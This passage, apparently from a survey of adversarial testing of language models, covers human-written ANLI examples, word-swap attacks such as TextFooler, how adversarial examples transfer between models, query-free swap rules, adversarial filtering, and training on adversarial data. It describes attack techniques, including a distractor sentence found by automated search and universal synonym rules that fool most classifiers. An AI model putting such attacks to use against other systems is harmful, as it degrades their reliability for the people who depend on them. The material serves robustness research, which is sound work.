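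Both methods can expose gaps in a model's knowledge of word meanings. If a model doesn't know that "galling" means "annoying", a word-swapping attack can reveal this, just as a human writer revealed a similar gap with "laid waste". An attack is therefore most likely to find equivalents of the lexical items in ANLI.

Writers would be unlikely to find "championship". With ten attempts per passage, they try sentences that seem likely to confuse a reader, and nothing about "championship" suggests that it would make a model label entailments as neutral. They would be even less likely to try the string "u^{b", which lowered one sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. If someone did type it into an ANLI hypothesis, the checkers would still have to accept it.

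Human-written examples can still reveal reliance on a common cue when researchers analyse them as a group. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI without their contexts. It scored 71.8% on SNLI but only 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. The giveaway words in the older datasets didn't help on items that had fooled a live model. This is consistent with writers mostly succeeding where those cues were absent or pointed to the wrong label, although ANLI's different passages may also have contributed. Unlike the trigger search, this result doesn't identify the words.

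Newer attacks on large language models make the division less sharp. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for short, irrelevant texts that lead reasoning models to wrong answers when added to maths problems. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o was the attacker, the cheaper DeepSeek V3 was attacked in place of the final target, and a third model judged the outputs. One sentence the search found was "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives."

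Adding that sentence to a problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, according to *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. A doubling could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%, so we can tell little from it about how often the models failed. The sentence is ordinary English and leaves the problem's solution unchanged, and the mistake occurs in multi-step reasoning, which a synonym swap would rarely disrupt. An automated search can therefore expose faults in reasoning if its rules let it add whole sentences. It still can't reveal that a model lacks a fact, because the original problem already contains everything the model needs.

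Kelly and colleagues borrowed from the automated attacks by writing close variants of each of their prompts. These variants help to show whether a model fails at the task itself or only with a particular wording. This is closer to a controlled comparison than ANLI's single hypotheses are, though a variant may differ from its original in several ways at once.

The cat sentence has a similar problem. Comparing results on the same maths problem with and without it can show that the sentence causes the extra errors, but the sentence adds length, changes the subject and is introduced as interesting. Finding out which of these distracts a model would require testing other sentences that each differ from the original in only one respect, such as an equally long remark about the quantities in the problem.

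## Whether examples made against one model defeat other and later models

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that wasn't used to make it. The search that found the sentence about cats used DeepSeek V3 as a cheaper stand-in for its final target, which works only if the two models share a weakness. How often examples transfer determines what testers can learn from a stored set about other models, including those released years later.

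### ANLI's rounds on other models

Nie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on the test set from each round of ANLI, where guessing would give 33%. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Training data | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (written against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (written against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 (the target) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
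| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (the target) | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (the target) |

RoBERTa, trained on the same data as the BERT model targeted in round 1, scored 47.6% on that round, so about half of the examples that had fooled BERT also fooled RoBERTa. The same RoBERTa model got only about 9% of MNLI items wrong. ANLI's longer and less familiar passages explain some of the difference, but BERT's errors were clearly a good predictor of RoBERTa's.

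The examples written against RoBERTa were also hard for BERT, which scored 28.9% on round 2 without any ANLI training. The three labels are equally common in the test sets, so random guessing would get about a third of the answers right. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which puts BERT's score about three standard errors below chance. BERT must therefore have been biased toward some of the same wrong answers as RoBERTa.

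Even so, part of the weakness was specific to RoBERTa. BERT trained on SNLI, MNLI and round 1 scored 32.6% on round 2, about 13 points more than the RoBERTa targets, which were trained on the same data plus FEVER. The gap in round 3 was also 13 points. The RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI also did badly on both rounds, so the weakness wasn't limited to the particular RoBERTa models that the writers faced.

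The effect on rankings is easiest to see in three models that Nie and colleagues trained on the same data (SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all of ANLI). XLNet is a pretrained network from the same period with a different design.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

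RoBERTa does better than BERT and XLNet on MNLI, and it leads BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT. On the rounds written against RoBERTa, it leads BERT by less than a point and trails XLNet by two to four points. The invented models f and g showed the same pattern, each doing worse on the set collected against it. The near-tie between RoBERTa and BERT is stronger evidence of this pattern than XLNet's small lead.

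### Filtering a test with each of 18 models

ANLI's targets were all versions of BERT or RoBERTa, too few to show how much the choice of target matters in general. Phang and colleagues varied the target using adversarial filtering, which makes a dataset harder by removing the items that are easy for a chosen model. Filtering needs no writers, so they could repeat it with 18 models, from a small network trained on very little text to the largest versions of DeBERTa, which were among the strongest models of 2021.

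Their method adapts an existing algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train the chosen model on a small part of the training data, and use it to convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the converted training data.
3. For each test item, calculate the share of these classifiers that predict the right label.
4. Remove the items for which this share reaches a set threshold, and repeat until a round removes few training items.

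They filtered the test data for SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest DeBERTa model had filtered it. But a few of the weakest models did slightly better on some tests as the filtering model grew stronger, possibly because they rely on simple cues that stronger models have learned to ignore.

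The ranking of the models changed with the filter, especially on SNLI and MNLI when the strongest models did the filtering. Some of this change is noise, because every model then scored between about 35% and 45%, so small differences could move a model several places. If 500 items were left, for example, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 2.2 points. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the filter.

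Phang and colleagues found that nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when tested on examples that a copy of the same pretrained model had filtered. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little room to fall. Noise can't explain this pattern, because it would have moved some models up, and none rose. The filtering copy and the tested copy were trained separately on the task, so they shared mainly what they had learned in pretraining. Retraining a model on the task therefore doesn't remove its disadvantage on a test that an earlier copy helped to select.

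Stronger filtering models also left items on which people disagreed more. SNLI and MNLI record five people's labels for each test item. Agreement was high among the items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever model was used. Among the remaining items, agreement fell steadily as the filtering model improved, so the hardest tests compared models largely on questions whose answers people dispute. To make use of these items, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

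A smaller experiment used human-written examples from ANLI and the three question sets that Bartolo and colleagues collected for *Beat the AI*. The models had trained only on ordinary data. About half scored at chance on ANLI's first round, while the stronger ones did much better. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat chance, and RoBERTa-Large, the target in both rounds, scored well below it. The question sets written against stronger targets were also harder for every model.

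Stronger models still tended to do better on these human-written sets, so the rankings were less distorted than with filtering. But only two of the models that people wrote examples against, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models, which is too few to measure how much more a dataset lowers its target's score than other models' scores. The targets were also all weaker than the DeBERTa models that distorted the rankings most when used for filtering. Phang and colleagues advise against judging the difficulty of such a dataset by the score of the model used to make it.

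### Passing altered texts to a second classifier

ANLI's writers knew nothing about a model's internals and had to rely on ideas about language, which may be why so many of their examples transferred. An attack algorithm, by contrast, chooses each word by its effect on one model's scores. Jin and colleagues took the texts that TextFooler had used to fool one classifier and tested two other classifiers on them. The table shows these results next to each classifier's accuracy when TextFooler attacked it directly. InferSent and ESIM are NLI networks that predate BERT.

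| Dataset | Model tested | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Accuracy on texts that fooled another model | Accuracy under direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 89.2% | 74.9% (LSTM), 84.1% (BERT) | 0.0% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 84.9% (convolutional), 85.1% (BERT) | 0.3% |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% (convolutional), 87.9% (LSTM) | 13.6% |
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% (ESIM), 58.2% (BERT) | 3.5% |
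| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5% | 62.7% (InferSent), 54.6% (BERT) | 5.1% |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4% | 67.7% (InferSent), 59.3% (ESIM) | 4.0% |

Film reviews that had fooled the convolutional network had almost no effect on BERT, which classified 90.2% correctly. Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, where BERT misclassified about 41% of the examples made against ESIM.

Invalid examples may account for some of the transfer on SNLI. If a word swap changes the right answer, every good model will disagree with the old label, which raises the transfer rate just as a shared weakness would. Jin and colleagues had people label the altered texts, and these labels matched the originals for 92% of short film reviews but only 85% of SNLI items.

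Jin and colleagues report that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transferred best, but their figures support this in only one of the four possible comparisons. ESIM did worse on the examples made against BERT than on those made against InferSent. The other three models tested on BERT's examples did at least slightly better on them than on examples made against a different model.

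### What makes two classifiers share errors

In a much larger study, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared 63 classifiers of news articles and short film reviews. They attacked each model with the genetic attack and with PWWS, which greedily swaps in synonyms from WordNet. For each model, they then took 500 examples that had fooled it and tested them on the others.

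The table shows how often PWWS examples on AG News fooled a second model. Each figure is an average over pairs of models, and the BERT group includes RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT.

| Made against | Tested on LSTM | Tested on two-way LSTM | Tested on convolutional network | Tested on BERT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Two-way LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
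| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT group | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer than half of the examples transferred, even between models of the same type. Examples made against an LSTM had a 19% chance of fooling a model in the BERT group, while those made against the BERT group had a 36% chance of fooling an LSTM. Similarly, in ANLI, RoBERTa correctly answered nearly half of the examples written against BERT, but BERT did no better than chance on those written against RoBERTa. Yuan and colleagues observed that models in the BERT group spread their attention over more words in a text, so changing a few words affects them less.

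To find out which differences between models matter most, they first needed a baseline. They trained each model twice with different random starting values and measured how often examples made against one copy fooled the other. They then changed one feature of the attacked model at a time and recorded how far transfer fell below that baseline, in percentage points:

| Feature that differs | AG News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | AG News, genetic attack | Film reviews, genetic attack |
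|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model splits up text | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Type of network | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Source of the word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The biggest obstacle to transfer was a difference in how models split text, whether into whole words, pieces of words or single letters. This makes sense for synonym swaps, because a model that reads whole words treats "contract" and "cut" as unrelated vocabulary entries and learns each from its own uses in the training data. A model that reads letters has no such entries, so it would react to the swap differently.

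The four features rank in the same order for both attacks, but the sizes of their effects differ. Under the genetic attack, examples transferred almost as well between different kinds of model as between two copies of the same model. Yuan and colleagues had removed a filter that would have rejected about 65% of this attack's candidate words, so the attack could choose from more words. The transfer rate therefore depends on the attack as well as on the two models.

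### Word swaps that work on almost every model

An attacker can also look for transfer on purpose. If an attack has to lower the average score of several different models, it can't rely on the peculiarities of one. Yuan and colleagues used a second genetic algorithm to choose which models to combine. It rated each combination S by how well its members' examples fooled the other models in the collection T:

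f(S) = average over t in T of [ max over s in S of ( min over attacks a of r(s, t, a) ) ]

Here r(s, t, a) is the share of examples made against model s with attack a that also fool model t. For each model t, the formula takes the weaker of the two attacks and then the best member of the combination. A combination scores well if it includes a close relative of every model outside it.

In most tests, examples from these combinations transferred better than examples from combinations a senior researcher had selected. Some transferred more often than examples typically do between two copies of the same model. Adding more than six models brought little further gain.

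Yuan and colleagues then used a combination of six models to derive general rules for replacing words. They tried every permitted swap in the training data and calculated how far each one moved the combined prediction away from the right label on average. One rule for positive reviews replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", and one for negative reviews replaces "bizarre" with "outlandish". They attacked each new text by applying the rules, most damaging first, to up to 30% of its words, without querying the target model.

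| Method | Queries per text (news / reviews) | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from six models | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
| PWWS, direct attack | 176 / 98 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic attack, direct | 381 / 131 | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

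On news articles, the fixed rules succeeded as often as PWWS, which queried each model more than a hundred times per text. On SNLI, the rules succeeded against three models that had not been used to make them at rates of 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4%, within two percentage points of TextFooler's rates on the same models.

The second row of the table suggests that much of this shared weakness comes from the training data. The rules in that row were made without a model, using only PMI, which measures how strongly a word is associated with a label in the training data. They still fooled the 63 models on 79% of film reviews. Models of quite different designs had evidently learned some of the same accidental associations from the same data, as Wallace and colleagues had found when they predicted trigger words from SNLI's word counts. The extra success of the rules from six models must come from something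 else, such as tendencies that neural networks share.

In some of these successful attacks, the model's answer is probably correct. One rule for positive reviews replaces "average" with the harsher "mediocre", and changing 30% of a 20-word review means changing six words. Other errors are harder to excuse. In a news story about a Senate committee reversing a House decision to cut NASA's budget, replacing "cut" with "contract" fooled all 63 models, although the topic had not changed.

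The weak transfer of TextFooler's film reviews is compatible with the success of these rules. TextFooler stops as soon as one model's prediction changes, so the text may only just cross that model's boundary between labels, and another model's boundary will be in a slightly different place. The rules keep adding swaps that hurt models in general. Searches for one phrase that works on many texts may benefit from a similar effect. The natural-sounding triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* came from a search on an LSTM, and they lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews, normally above 91%, by 14% to 51%. They also lowered the accuracy of a second LSTM, trained on IMDB, by 18% to 34%.

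### Why a new model needs a new attack

Suppose a review has 1,000 permitted versions and each of two models misclassifies 20 of them. An attack on the first model finds one of its 20 errors and stores that version. Over many such reviews, the second model would classify 98% of the stored versions correctly if the two models' errors are unrelated, and 50% if the models share half of their errors. A thorough attack on the second model itself would find an error for every review, so its accuracy would be 0%.

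BERT's results on IMDB are an example of this. It classified 88% to 90% of the reviews that had fooled the older networks correctly, which alone would suggest that it was almost immune to word swaps. When TextFooler attacked it directly, its accuracy was 13.6%. Anyone who compares a new model's accuracy on stored texts with an old model's accuracy under attack will therefore tend to overestimate progress in robustness, because the stored texts were made to fool older models.

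A stored set can still show that a new model is weak, because each valid example that fools the model is a real failure. But a high score doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who can adapt. AdvGLUE's transfer filter keeps a stored set useful for longer by keeping only the texts that fool several models. However, this discards examples of weaknesses peculiar to one model, and the set never covered weaknesses that only a later model has.

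Repeating an automated attack on a new classifier takes little effort, but repeating ANLI's procedure means paying people to write examples against each new model. Most benchmarks that people wrote against live models therefore stay fixed. This keeps their scores comparable over time, but the models they were written against become increasingly outdated.

### Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 to 2026

The first scores that Phan and colleagues reported for Humanity's Last Exam, in January 2025, include four of the models used to screen its questions and four others:

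| Model | Used in the screening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| o3-mini | no | 13.4% (text-only questions) |

The best score on the full set was 8.0%. Grok 2 wasn't used to choose the questions, but it did no better than the models that were. Questions that defeated one group of models in late 2024 thus transferred almost completely to others of the same generation. o3-mini scored higher still, but on a different set of questions from most of the models, so its lead over o1 doesn't measure the effect of the screening. Phan and colleagues also warn that small differences between scores this close to zero are weak evidence of progress.

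Later models scored higher. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to an online summary of Anthropic's evaluation. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test by the firm Artificial Analysis, although it refused 9% of the questions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

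Within two years, the best score rose from 8% to 74%. The higher score was achieved with tools, which the models of early 2025 didn't have. Tools added about eight points to Claude Mythos Preview's score, so they account for only a small part of the rise. Web access also lets a model find the published answers. When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Claude Mythos Preview had looked it up. These measures don't rule out that some of the 2,500 public questions were in a model's training data.

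Wrong official answers limit how much further the scores can rise. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Correct physics could therefore earn at most about 84% on these questions. The recheck by Zhai and colleagues suggested that around a quarter of all text-only questions had a fault that could affect scores. Unless the organisers have since corrected most of these faults, 74.2% may be fairly close to what a model could score by answering correctly.

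### Humanity's First Exam and newer models

The screening for Humanity's First Exam was much looser, since a prompt qualified if it produced one failure in twenty runs. Even a prompt that all five screening models answered correctly 95% of the time would have had a 64% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.95²⁰). The test therefore includes prompts that models fail only occasionally as well as prompts that expose lasting weaknesses, so we should expect high scores on a single try.

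Kelly and colleagues published scores for 18 models in November 2026. They ran each of the 544 prompts six times on every model and calculated two main figures. One is the ordinary score for a single try. The other is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total. If a model gets c of the six runs right on a prompt, the chance that four runs drawn from them are all correct is:

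C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five of six runs correct, the single-try score is 83%, but this chance is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the figure for the family.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
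| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first five models in the table averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires every answer to be right. This measure separates models whose ordinary scores are close. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

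GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% when 16 answers in a row had to be correct. The second score would have been only 70% (0.978¹⁶) if its errors had fallen at random, but they were concentrated in about 2% of the prompts, which it got wrong nearly every time. Other models were less consistent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never answered correctly and half from prompts that it answered correctly only some of the time.

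Models from different companies often failed on the same wording. In prompt families where at least three models made errors, the hardest of the four prompts accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined.

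Types of task that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64), so these shared failures don't simply reflect questions that are hard for everyone. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and few in counting objects, where models did badly. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading an image. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with images, so the overall scores somewhat understate their reliability with text alone.

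Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting the prompts, so the initial screening couldn't target their errors the way ANLI's test sets targeted BERT's. However, the researchers used results from some of the tested models to help decide which families to audit and which variant to drop from each. Where no variant had a fault, they dropped an easy one. All 18 models also come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models were used for the screening. If related pretrained models share weaknesses, as they did in the filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues, a model from another company might do better on these prompts than its general ability would suggest.

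## What training on each kind of example improves

Developers can add the examples that fooled a model to its training data, hoping the next version will handle similar ones. The retrained model usually does better on new examples from the same source, whether that source is human writers or an automated attack. Whether it does better on anything else depends on how researchers chose the examples, how many they used and what they tested.

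### Question writers assigned at random

Comparing ANLI with SNLI can't isolate the effect of having a live model, because the two datasets also differ in their passages, writers and pay. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of these differences by randomly assigning 741 Mechanical Turk workers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (another pretrained network of the period) or to write questions without a model.

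All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned a base pay of 75 cents per passage for writing five questions and highlighting the answers. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, which could double their pay.

Kaushik and colleagues then kept the passages on which at least one question had fooled the model. They built three training sets with equal numbers of questions from each passage:

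- **Fooling:** only the questions that had fooled the model.
- **Mixed:** a random draw from all the questions that the adversarial group had written, whether or not they had fooled the model.
- **Ordinary:** a random draw from the questions of the group that had no model.

For BERT, each set had 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages. This averages 3.3 fooling questions out of five per passage, so at least about two-thirds of the mixed set had probably fooled BERT too.

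The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over ten training runs. The middle columns are the question sets Bartolo and colleagues had collected against three live models. The last column averages the results on 12 outside datasets, from trivia to biomedical questions.

| Model trained | Training questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | 12 outside datasets |
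|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fooling | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | Mixed | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| BERT | Fooling | 25.1 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 23.4 |
| BERT | Mixed | 29.6 | 16.4 | 12.4 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 30.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 33.2 |

Training on questions that had fooled a model, instead of ordinary ones, raised RoBERTa's scores on the adversarial sets by 6 to 10 points. BERT gained much less, and did worse on the questions written to fool BiDAF. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool it did not raise its scores on these sets.

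Ordinary questions were better training data for the outside datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. RoBERTa did better with ordinary questions than with fooling ones on every dataset except DROP, where the fooling questions raised its score from 24.4% to 34.1%. DROP resembles the adversarial data because people also wrote its questions against a live model.

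The mixed set did better than the fooling set in nearly every comparison. BERT lost an average of 3.0 points on outside datasets after training on the mixed set and 9.8 after training on the fooling set, although the two sets probably shared most of their questions. Most of the loss therefore came from leaving out the questions that BERT could answer. One likely reason is that selecting questions the model got wrong also selects for wrong labels. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study, and the bonus didn't depend on their verdict.

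Adding the new questions to the 23,100 that BERT had originally trained on, instead of replacing them, reduced the effect. BERT then scored 6.1 points lower on the outside datasets with the fooling questions added, and 1.8 points lower with the mixed set added, than with the ordinary questions added.

### How the bonus changed the questions

The incentive made the questions only slightly harder. Before any of this training, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 29.6% of the held-out mixed questions and 32.5% of the ordinary ones. The incentive had a larger effect on the kind of question people asked.

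In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the mixed ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. The first drop came from the writers, who evidently learned that BERT was good at finding dates, and the second came from keeping only the questions that fooled it. "Who" questions fell in the same way, from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587.

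A model trained on the fooling questions therefore got about a third as much practice with "when" questions. Bowman and Dahl worried about the same gap in adversarial test sets. A gap in a training set can leave the new model without a skill that the old one had.

Kaushik and colleagues also looked for questions that need numerical reasoning and found 7 in a sample of 100 ordinary questions, 18 in the mixed sample and 11 in the fooling sample. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the samples for ELECTRA showed no such increase. A few workers took an easier route to the bonus by asking about the text itself, which was against the instructions. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

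### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when the process continues for many rounds. To make this affordable, they limited the NLI task to ten passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and two labels, entailed or not entailed.

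Wallace and colleagues collected 20 rounds of hypotheses in three ways, with 550 hypotheses per round for each method. One group of workers wrote without a model. A second group faced a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout. The third faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Other workers labelled each hypothesis, and it stayed in the data only if three out of three or four out of five of them agreed.

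Experts wrote the final test without using a model. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 items, and five other NLI researchers wrote 320. Crowdworkers then labelled the items, and Wallace and colleagues dropped 21 on which too few people chose the official answer. People got 93.2% of the rest right.

For the first four rounds, training on ordinary hypotheses produced the best model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial hypotheses kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated target scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data from the fixed target scored between the two.

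The hypotheses themselves also differed:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of entailments among hypotheses with high word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert test after training on them | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

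In the last round, a worker with no model to fool wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. Another worker fooled the updated model by writing that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. Longer and more varied hypotheses with fewer giveaway cues may explain why the final model was better.

The last row of the table shows that the benefit extended to a different kind of model from the one the writers had faced. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors when trained on the updated target's data than when trained on ordinary data, a smaller gain than RoBERTa's.

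Adversarial hypotheses cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because adding more ordinary data was by then hardly helping.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement may come from the number of examples per passage. The total number can't explain it by itself, because Kaushik and colleagues trained on more examples. But their questions were spread over thousands of passages, about three to a passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended with about 700 hypotheses for each passage. If adversarial examples are varied and difficult, a model may need many on the same material before it can learn anything general from them. In the 20-round study, ordinary data gave better results at first, which fits this explanation.

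Wallace and colleagues also chose their examples differently, training on every hypothesis that passed the checks, including those the model had answered correctly. Their data therefore resembles the mixed set in the question-answering study, which did much less harm than the fooling set. They checked every label as well.

The two studies differed most in their tests. The expert items concerned the same ten passages as the training data, whereas the 12 outside datasets had different sources and styles of question. Wallace and colleagues tried their three final models on MNLI and on HANS, a test that McCoy and colleagues built to expose reliance on word overlap. All three scored about the same as the model they had started from. Neither study found a general advantage for adversarial data on unfamiliar material, but they differ on whether it does harm there.

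Wallace and colleagues hope that the same process with many more passages would produce a generally robust model, but their experiment can't show whether it would. At 1,100 hypotheses per passage, covering the 10,000 passages in the question-answering study would take 11 million hypotheses, although a model might need fewer for each new passage if the passages raise similar problems. It is also unclear how long the gains would last. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy was levelling off, and progress can stall in Shirali and colleagues' theory of repeated rounds.

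### What ANLI taught RoBERTa

ANLI's three rounds fall between these two designs, with an updated target but thousands of passages. To separate the effect of ANLI from the effect of having more data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal amount of ANLI. They did this at two sizes, and the larger was that of SNLI and MNLI combined, about 943,000 items. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the development sets:

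| Training data | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, SNLI and MNLI only | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Smaller set, part replaced by ANLI | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Full set, SNLI and MNLI only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Full set, part replaced by ANLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

The swap raised scores on ANLI by 9 to 28 points and changed those on SNLI and MNLI by half a point at most. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more efficient than normally collected data, which is clearly true for ANLI's own items. But the ANLI training set also has longer passages from the same kinds of source as the test items, and no comparison group wrote about those passages without a model, so some of the gain may come from familiar material.

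Some of the improvement from training on ANLI also seems to come from seeing examples by the same writers in training. RoBERTa's score rose 20.9 points on the whole test set, from 32.8% to 53.7%, but only 16.0 points on items by writers reserved for testing, from 33.7% to 49.7%. The difference is nearly a quarter of the overall gain, though Nie and colleagues call it negligible.

A better test of what the model learned is a set of "stress tests" that other researchers had designed, each aimed at one weakness. These are RoBERTa's scores after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and after adding ANLI:

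| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Training on ANLI improved numerical reasoning on the stress test by 18.5 points. This makes sense because more than 30% of the development items in ANLI's first two rounds involved numbers, and the training examples were collected the same way. The gain is also the best evidence that the model learned something from ANLI that it could use elsewhere, since the stress test was not written to resemble ANLI.

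The other gains are small or absent. Nie and colleagues also describe ANLI as particularly useful for negation and word overlap, but RoBERTa's scores on these hardly changed. The spelling-error test is the closest of these tests to an automated attack, although no algorithm searched for the most damaging errors. ANLI's writers had little reason to misspell words, and their examples did not improve the model's handling of misspelled text.

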